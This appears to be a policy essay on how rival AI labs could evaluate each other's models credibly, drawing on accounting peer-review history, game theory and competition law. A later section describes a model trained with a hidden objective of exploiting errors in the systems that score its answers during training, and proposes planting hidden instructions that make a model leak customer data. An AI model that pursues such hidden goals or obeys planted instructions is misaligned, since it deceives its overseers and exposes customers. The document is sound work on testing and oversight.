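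Compulsory publication can also discourage testing. Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite showed in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985) that a seller who must reveal every test result may prefer not to test at all. An exchange partly avoids this because the labs agree on a list of tests beforehand and each runs them on the other's model. But a lab could still press for a shorter list, or refuse to take part.

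A register needs a fixed publication deadline. Without one, a lab could mark an unwelcome score "analysis in progress" until the tested model is out of date, and readers would not know whether the lab was hiding the result or was just slow. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published less than two months after they finished testing, so a deadline of 60 days after the last trial looks realistic for a similar exchange.

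To meet a deadline, the labs may have to publish before they have resolved every doubtful grade, and correct the report later. The deadline may also arrive before a lab has fixed a dangerous flaw. Google's Project Zero, which looks for security flaws in software, normally gives companies 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. Similarly, the labs could publish the failure rate on time and withhold the working attack for up to 90 more days.

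Publishing both labs' reports on the same day, as the two companies did in 2025, keeps either lab from using the other's report to decide how harsh to be. This works only if both labs give the arbiter their complete results before either sees the other's. The faster lab has to wait for the slower one, but the deadline limits the wait.

Some findings are too urgent to hold for a joint release. If Lab A discovers that Model B will give usable instructions for making a weapon, Lab A should tell Lab B at once and record the date. Lab B can then fix the model, but the report should still include the score from before the fix.

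The arbiter would keep a redaction log listing each cut's place and length, the lab that asked for it, its category, and whether it affected a conclusion. For example, the arbiter might record that Lab B had asked to remove 12 lines from a jailbreak transcript because they contained a working attack, and that the cut did not change the failure rate. The arbiter would see the full text and decide whether the reason was genuine. It could also check whether the labs applied the same rule to both models, since Lab A might want to publish an attack on Model B while calling a similar attack on Model A too dangerous to publish.

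METR's reviews provide precedents for most of this. In March 2026 METR assessed the redactions in one of Anthropic's risk reports after seeing the unredacted version. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. But METR did not have the final decision on redactions under Anthropic's terms, and the arbiter of an exchange would need it.

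The main drawback of a log is that both labs must trust the same outsider with their secrets. That outsider needs secure systems and enough expertise to recognise a false claim of secrecy. Some entries will also be uninformative. METR found a few redactions hard to describe without revealing what they concealed, and for those the log could give only the category and the effect on the conclusion.

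Lab B might withdraw after seeing how badly Model B had done and blame a legal dispute. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the dispute was real, so withdrawing would hide the result much as failing to register the test would. The contract could let Lab A publish everything it has found about Model B if Lab B leaves after the first trial. The arbiter should also publish what Lab B had found about Model A, so that Lab A couldn't gain by provoking Lab B into leaving.

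This rule may have the biggest drawback, because it could stop a cautious lab from signing. The published results would probably also be incomplete, so the arbiter would have to say which tests had reached their planned number of trials. The contract must also let the arbiter keep the data, or there may be nothing left to publish.

Lab A's plan for the bank test ends on 15 January. If the other tests finish by then, the labs could follow this timetable.

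| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 8 January | Both labs file their registers with the arbiter |
| 15 January | The last trial ends |
| 12 February | The arbiter receives both sets of results and then shows each lab the other's |
| 22 February | Last day to point out factual errors or request redactions |
| 8 March | The arbiter decides on the redactions and completes the log |
| 16 March | The arbiter publishes both reports, the register and the log, whether or not both labs are ready |

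Only the last date needs to be absolute. If a lab misses the February deadline for its results, the arbiter can publish the raw scores from the logs it already holds.

### After publication

Companies may not act on a published result. Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) examined 449 evaluation reports by governments, academics and other outside organisations, and classified 179 of their findings as significant risks. For 154 of these (86%), it found no specific and proportionate public response from the company, such as a new safeguard that the company linked to the finding. Some companies may have fixed a problem without saying so, or without crediting the evaluator, so the true rate of inaction could be lower.

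A reciprocal evaluation could make such a gap easier to see. The register could have a last column in which the evaluated lab states, within 90 days of publication, what it changed or why it changed nothing. If Lab B says it has stopped Model B from leaking customers' data, Lab A can check with new scripts in the next round.

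## Mutual leniency, retaliation and the choice of a referee

If Lab A and Lab B plan to test each other again, each can answer a harsh report with a harsh one and a kind report with a kind one. The threat of a harsh reply discourages Lab A from exaggerating the flaws of Lab B's model, but also from reporting them accurately.

### When leniency pays

Suppose each model has one serious flaw that only the rival lab has found. A lab that publishes its rival's flaw wins customers worth 2 units. The lab whose flaw comes out loses 3, because some of its customers go to the rival and others stop buying from either lab. In each cell of the table, Lab A's result comes first.

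| | Lab B stays quiet about Model A | Lab B publishes Model A's flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A stays quiet about Model B | 0, 0 | −3, 2 |
| Lab A publishes Model B's flaw | 2, −3 | −1, −1 |

In a single exchange, Lab A does better by publishing, regardless of what Lab B does. It gets 2 instead of 0 if Lab B stays quiet, and −1 instead of −3 if Lab B publishes. The same is true for Lab B, so both publish and customers learn about both flaws.

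Repetition can reverse this. Suppose each lab stays quiet as long as the other does, but publishes in every later round once the other has published. Staying quiet is worth 0 in every round. Publishing is worth 2 now and costs 1 in each later round. If the chance of a further round is always r, the labs can expect r / (1 − r) more rounds, so leniency is stable if:

r / (1 − r) ≥ 2, or r ≥ 2/3

Two labs can therefore evaluate each other leniently if they expect at least two more rounds on average. They need no secret agreement, because each only has to remember what the other published last time.

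The result also depends on where the customers go. If everyone who left Lab B went to Lab A, a lab would gain 3 by publishing and lose 3 when its rival published. If both published, neither would lose anything on balance, so they would have no reason to be lenient. A flaw that both models share has the opposite effect, because publishing it wins few customers. If the gain is 1 and the loss is 3, leniency is stable even when the chance of another round is only one in three.

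A fixed last round weakens mutual leniency, because neither lab has to fear retaliation after it. If both expect to publish unfavorable results in the last round, they have no reason to hold them back in the round before, and so on back to the first. But labs may not reason that far ahead, and they can sign a new contract when the old one ends.

A fine for hiding flaws is more dependable. With an 80% chance of another round, the labs expect four more, so a lab that stops being lenient gains 2 units and then loses 4, a net loss of 2. A lab that stays lenient would risk the fine in five rounds on average, so an expected fine of more than 0.4 units per round would outweigh that loss. A 10% chance of a fine of 5 units would be enough.

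### Accountants who reviewed one another

American accounting firms provide the closest precedent. In 1977 their professional institute, the AICPA, set up a programme in which firms reviewed each other's quality controls at least once every three years. Peer review became compulsory for the institute's member firms in 1988, according to *From peer review to PCAOB inspections* (Löhlein, 2016), a survey of 47 studies. A firm could ask for a team assembled by the AICPA or by an association of firms, but more than 90% chose another firm as their reviewer.

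*The credibility of self-regulation* (Hilary and Lennox, 2005) reports that the AICPA let accounting firms choose their reviewers but banned reciprocal reviews because it feared collusion. Under the same rule, Lab B could not review Lab A after Lab A had reviewed Lab B. Hilary and Lennox found no reciprocal reviews in their sample, so firms seem to have obeyed the ban.

The ban did not make the largest firms strict with one another. Peer review never produced an adverse or qualified report on a major firm in 25 years, according to PCAOB's *Independent Oversight of the Auditing Profession*, a speech by a member of the board that later took over inspecting public companies' auditors. The speaker recalled that an official at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had predicted people would see the system as "mutual back scratching". The speaker had an interest in criticising the old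 system, but SEC staff had apparently reached a similar view before the scandals broke. CNN/Money's *SEC cut accounting report* (2002), relaying the *Wall Street Journal*, described an abandoned SEC study of reviews of the five largest firms. SEC staff had found that the final assessments often ignored what they considered major mistakes.

The best-known case is Deloitte & Touche's review of Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron. Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001 after admitting that it had overstated its earnings. *Arthur Andersen's Audit Standards Pass Review*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that around the same time Deloitte gave Andersen a favourable opinion after examining 240 of its audits. The profession's Public Oversight Board had sent three or four of its own auditors to monitor the work. Deloitte had also carried out Andersen's previous review,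 in 1998, and reported no problems.

Accountancy Age's *Andersen audits slated by DTT* (2002) reported that Deloitte had extended the review to the Houston office responsible for Enron. Deloitte criticised the documentation of some procedures and Andersen's communications with audit committees, the directors who oversee a company's audit, but its overall opinion was still clean.

This doesn't prove that Deloitte was returning a favour or hoping for one. Peer reviewers interviewed staff and checked a sample of files, but did not directly test whether the audits were right. The AICPA also barred them from examining any audit involved in a lawsuit, which excluded some of the audits most likely to have gone wrong. But even with a competitor's expertise, extra checks and outside monitors, the review produced no public warning about Andersen.

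### Reviews that clients believed

Hilary and Lennox found better results among smaller firms. They examined 1,001 reviews issued between 1997 and 2003 and counted the public-company clients that each firm gained or lost in the following year.

| Reviewer's opinion | Number of firms | Average change in clients |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 453 | +3.5% |
| Acceptable, with at least one significant weakness | 507 | −0.3% |
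| Serious or very serious weaknesses | 41 | −6.8% |

Hilary and Lennox checked in two ways whether clients were simply leaving firms they already knew were bad. Opinions had no significant association with client changes in the year before the opinions came out, and clients responded only to weaknesses they could not have observed themselves. Firms with clean opinions were also less likely to have clients whose misleading accounts led to SEC enforcement. The reviews therefore seem to have contained real information, although three quarters of the firms had no net change in clients.

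Hilary and Lennox found that reviewers were harsher on firms they competed with. They counted two firms as competitors if both were national or if they had offices within a set distance of each other. Competing reviewers may have looked harder for problems, or they may have exaggerated them. Hilary and Lennox were more concerned about the opposite error, that clients would trust a clean opinion from a reviewer that had no reason to be strict.

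These results are hard to apply to the largest firms. The median firm in the sample had 25 staff and one public-company client. Only seven firms were national, and the researchers left out Andersen because its review coincided with the Enron scandal. A small firm reviewing a local competitor was in something like a single exchange, since the competitor could not review it in return. The five largest firms had only a few possible reviewers, met repeatedly and shared an interest in avoiding government inspection. The payoff table predicts leniency under those conditions, and the leading AI developers resemble the five largest firms more than the small ones.

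### Public inspectors who published less

The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 replaced peer review of public companies' auditors with inspections by a new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Its inspectors do not work for audit firms, fees from public companies fund it, and the SEC oversees it. Yet Lennox and Pittman (2010), in *Auditing the auditors*, found that clients did not respond to its reports, judging by market share, which firms were no more likely to gain or lose when inspectors disclosed more weaknesses.

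Lennox and Pittman attributed this to what the reports left out. By law, the PCAOB keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. Its reports also give no overall grade. Peer reviewers had published both the criticisms and a grade. The finding is therefore weak evidence of how well the inspectors worked. Lennox and Pittman discuss a study by Gunny and Zhang, which found that inspection reports were linked to the quality of clients' accounts and peer reviews were not. Löhlein describes another study, which found that inspectors disclosed more weaknesses of some kinds than even unfavourable peer reviews had.

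Lennox and Pittman also found signs that firms had manipulated peer review. A firm was more likely to change its reviewer after a bad opinion, and the worst firms were the most likely to leave the programme once public inspections began. Löhlein cites a survey in which almost half of the firms admitted working on the files selected for review before handing them over. A fifth could choose which audits the reviewer saw, and most of those firms picked low-risk ones.

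Lab A and Lab B can avoid some of these problems by contract. Neither should be able to replace its evaluator after a bad report, and the report should give a clear result for each test. The referee should check the labs' procedures and also rerun a sample of trials. The PCAOB is still debating how to balance these two kinds of check. Its chair wants inspections to focus mainly on firms' quality-control systems, according to CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair charts new course for audit inspections*. The PCAOB speech *Confidence in the Capital Markets* warns against abandoning reviews of individual audits before finding out whether they have done the most to improve quality.

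### Retaliation through access

A lab can also retaliate outside the exchange. When Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude in August 2025, it said OpenAI had broken its terms of use. Both companies said the withdrawal had nothing to do with their safety tests, and nothing on record contradicts them. But outsiders would find it hard to tell a genuine dispute over terms from retaliation.

The contract between Lab A and Lab B could therefore give safety testers their own accounts, which would stay open during a commercial dispute. Only the arbiter could suspend an account, for reasons listed beforehand, such as using Model B's answers to train Model A. The final report would mention any suspension and why it happened.

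### What competition law allows

Rivals that cooperate also have to consider competition law. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that courts usually condemn an agreement without examining its effects if it fixes prices, divides markets or limits output. They judge most other agreements by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

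A court would probably weigh the effects of joint safety testing, because such testing is not in itself one of those prohibited agreements. Lab A and Lab B could then defend an agreement on tests, grading and publication as a way of giving customers better information. They should not discuss prices or decide which of them will sell to which banks. Release plans are also sensitive, so if the next round depends on new models, each lab should give its release dates only to the arbiter.

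The law is less clear than the labs would like. Until 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had joint guidelines recognising that collaboration between competitors can benefit consumers. Anthropic has asked regulators for guidance on which kinds of safety cooperation they allow. State attorneys general and private companies can also sue, so an assurance from one federal agency would not remove all the risk.

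The hardest case arises when a test finds something dangerous. Felstead considers four ways in which labs might then pause development:

| Arrangement | Risk under US competition law |
|---|---|
| Each lab decides for itself | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Labs sign a contract to pause | Considerable, because it limits output |
| A shared auditor's finding about one lab obliges the others to pause | Still a concern, though an independent auditor and objective tests would help the defence |
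| A law requires the pause | None |

An exchange contract should therefore require the labs to report dangers but let each decide on its own release. The earlier proposal to restrict both labs' advertising to approved sentences also needs care, because rivals who agree on what they may advertise can weaken competition. The restriction is easier to defend if it covers only claims about the joint results and leaves the labs free to criticise each other using other evidence.

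Competition law offers little protection against mutual leniency. An explicit deal between labs to hide each other's flaws could be illegal, but section 1 requires an agreement. Felstead notes that courts have declined to treat tacit coordination as a violation, and tacit coordination is enough to produce the leniency in the payoff table.

### Planting flaws to test the testers

To fine a lab for leniency, the arbiter has to show that the lab missed or hid something. One way to do this is to plant a flaw and see whether the evaluating lab reports it.

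Anthropic ran an auditing game of this kind in 2025. Its researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective of exploiting known errors in the systems that score a model's answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. The three teams that had access to the model's inner workings and training data found it, while the fourth could only send prompts and failed. Four teams are too few to establish a success rate, but the result matters for reciprocal evaluations because Lab A can also only send prompts to Model B. If Lab A misses a planted flaw, the arbiter should find out whether an independent team with the same access would have found it.

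Only Lab B can retrain Model B, but if Lab B made a deliberately flawed copy to test Lab A, it could tell Lab A what to look for. The arbiter could instead plant a flaw by changing Model B's instructions. If Lab A's requests pass through an account the arbiter controls, the arbiter could add a hidden line telling the model to reveal a customer's balance to any caller who mentions a death in the family. An easier check is to mix a few invented transcripts containing leaks with the real ones. That would show whether Lab A reports what it reads, but not whether it searches hard. In both cases, the arbiter has to remove the planted failures before calculating Model B's score.

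A single planted flaw is a weak test, because even a diligent lab can miss it. Suppose a diligent lab finds each planted flaw 90% of the time and a careless one 40% of the time. With three planted flaws, the diligent lab would miss two or more about 3% of the time, and the careless lab about 65% of the time. Planting flaws also discourages a lab from hiding real ones, since the lab can't be sure which flaws the arbiter planted.

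### Who could be the referee

Lab A and Lab B could take their arbiter from a government institute, a nonprofit evaluator or an industry body.

| | Government institute | Nonprofit evaluator | Industry standards body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Sells no models, but its government has its own aims | Sells no models, but its staff often have ties to the labs | The labs it judges would create it |
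| Funding | Taxes | Outside sources, if it refuses money from labs | Probably its members |
| Skill | Strongest on security and weapons risks | Strong on agents and on reviewing companies' safety claims | Could recruit from the labs |
| Access | Agreements with developers, some of them secret | Separate terms with each company | Could make access a condition of membership |

Leading American developers have agreed to let the US government test their models before release. According to *U.S. to evaluate upcoming models*, the tests focus on cybersecurity, biological risks and chemical weapons, so they would not show whether Model B leaks bank data or flatters its users. The government did not disclose the terms. Forlini (2026), in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that in June the government effectively took two Anthropic models off the market with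 export controls, then worked with the company to strengthen their security. A referee with that much power could make a lab cooperate, but neither the labs nor their customers could easily challenge a verdict based on an unpublished standard.

The PCAOB shows that a public body can lose credibility even with secure funding. CFO Brew's *The PCAOB should not be a black box, chair says* (2026) reports that its chair, Jim Logothetis, has said it "has been politicized". Logothetis is a retired auditor from EY, one of the firms the PCAOB inspects. JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* notes that new administrations have replaced board members before.

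Nonprofit evaluators face fewer political pressures but have closer personal ties to the labs. METR says it takes no money from leading AI developers, but *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics point to its connections. One of the lead investigators of an incident at OpenAI is married to a man who later joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, and an Anthropic employee had recently moved to METR. METR replied that the board appointment came after the investigation had ended. Because the field is so small, a ban on all connections would exclude many of the best testers. The arbiter could instead publish its connections and keep anyone who has recently worked for either lab off the case.

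The industry body is the least independent of the three. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning one, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, modelled on FINRA, the organisation that regulates American stockbrokers (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). But FINRA answers to a federal regulator, and the new body would not. The Chinese financial site JRJ (2026) reported that the companies had disagreed about this. OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted the labs to act without the government, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted it involved.

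A later JRJ report (2026) says the body would set qualifications for independent auditors and that its founders were still discussing whether it should test models itself. Setting qualifications could help Lab A and Lab B find a competent referee, but it would also let the three founders influence who may judge them. Other developers may not accept the result. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, reported that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had advised President Trump against the idea.

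The members of the accountants' Public Oversight Board came from outside the profession, but accounting firms' dues paid for it. GAO's *The Accounting Profession* (2002), a report by Congress's audit office, found that the board's charter capped its budget at $5.2 million, although an expert panel had recommended that the board set its own. The AICPA also rejected a proposal to make peer reviewers answer to the board as their client. Lennox and Pittman add that the AICPA once withdrew its funding in a dispute over the board's powers. An industry body for AI would need funding that its member labs could not withhold, and a majority of governors from outside the industry.

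For an exchange starting now, a nonprofit that takes no money from either lab looks like the best choice, with a government institute handling tests that involve weapons. Both labs could pay the full fee into a locked account before testing starts, or a foundation could pay it. The contract would also have to give the nonprofit powers it otherwise lacks. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour by themselves, and that companies must also be obliged to fix what the testers find.

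### Whether a good referee still needs the rivals

If Lab A and Lab B can find a skilled and independent referee, they could let it do all the testing. The referee wouldn't compete with either lab for customers or have to fear a bad report from them in return. Embedded evaluators can also see unreleased models, which a rival usually can't. By July 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all wanted outside scrutiny of leading models before release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). American auditing moved from peer review to independent inspection in 2002, at least for the auditors of public companies.

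Auditing also shows that a referee without practitioners may lack expertise. Löhlein describes research in which partners at large audit firms said that public inspectors understood the firms' methods less well than internal reviewers did. The partners had an obvious reason to belittle their inspectors, but another study found individual cases in which inspectors overlooked the riskiest part of an audit or drew the wrong conclusion because they lacked experience. AI developers have a similar advantage in expertise, since they see every day how their own models fail. The 2025 exchange also combined two very different sets of tests, which a single referee might not have thought of.

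Rivals also have a motive that a referee lacks. In the payoff table, a lab wins customers by exposing its competitor's flaw, while a referee gains nothing comparable and may worry about losing access. Hilary and Lennox found that competitors wrote harsher reviews, which suggests that this motive has some effect in practice. The motive is useful when a rival is looking for flaws, but it does harm when the rival also decides how serious they are.

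Lab A and Lab B could therefore search for flaws and leave the verdict to the referee. Lab A would submit the prompts it thought most likely to make Model B fail. The referee would run them on both models, add its own tests, grade the answers and publish the results. Lab A could still be lenient by withholding its best prompts, but a prize could discourage that. Suppose an outside fund pays a lab 1 unit for each serious flaw that the referee can reproduce, so that exaggerating earns nothing. If both labs disclose what they know, the payment raises each lab's payoff from −1 to 0, the same as if both had stayed quiet. A lab that discloses while the other stays quiet gets 3, so leniency is no longer stable, however many rounds the labs expect.

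More participants would also weaken the link between one report and the next. According to Rubio-Licht, Elon Musk called on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several Chinese companies in September 2026 to test each other's models before release. Curi noted that some people thought this unlikely because the companies compete so fiercely. But even one more developer would help. If Lab A tested Lab B, Lab B tested a Lab C, and Lab C tested Lab A, no lab would test its own evaluator. The referee could draw the order by lot each round, so that Lab B would not know whether it would soon be testing Model A. Three labs would still need the prize and the planted flaws, because the large accounting firms went easy on one another even though their reviews were not reciprocal.
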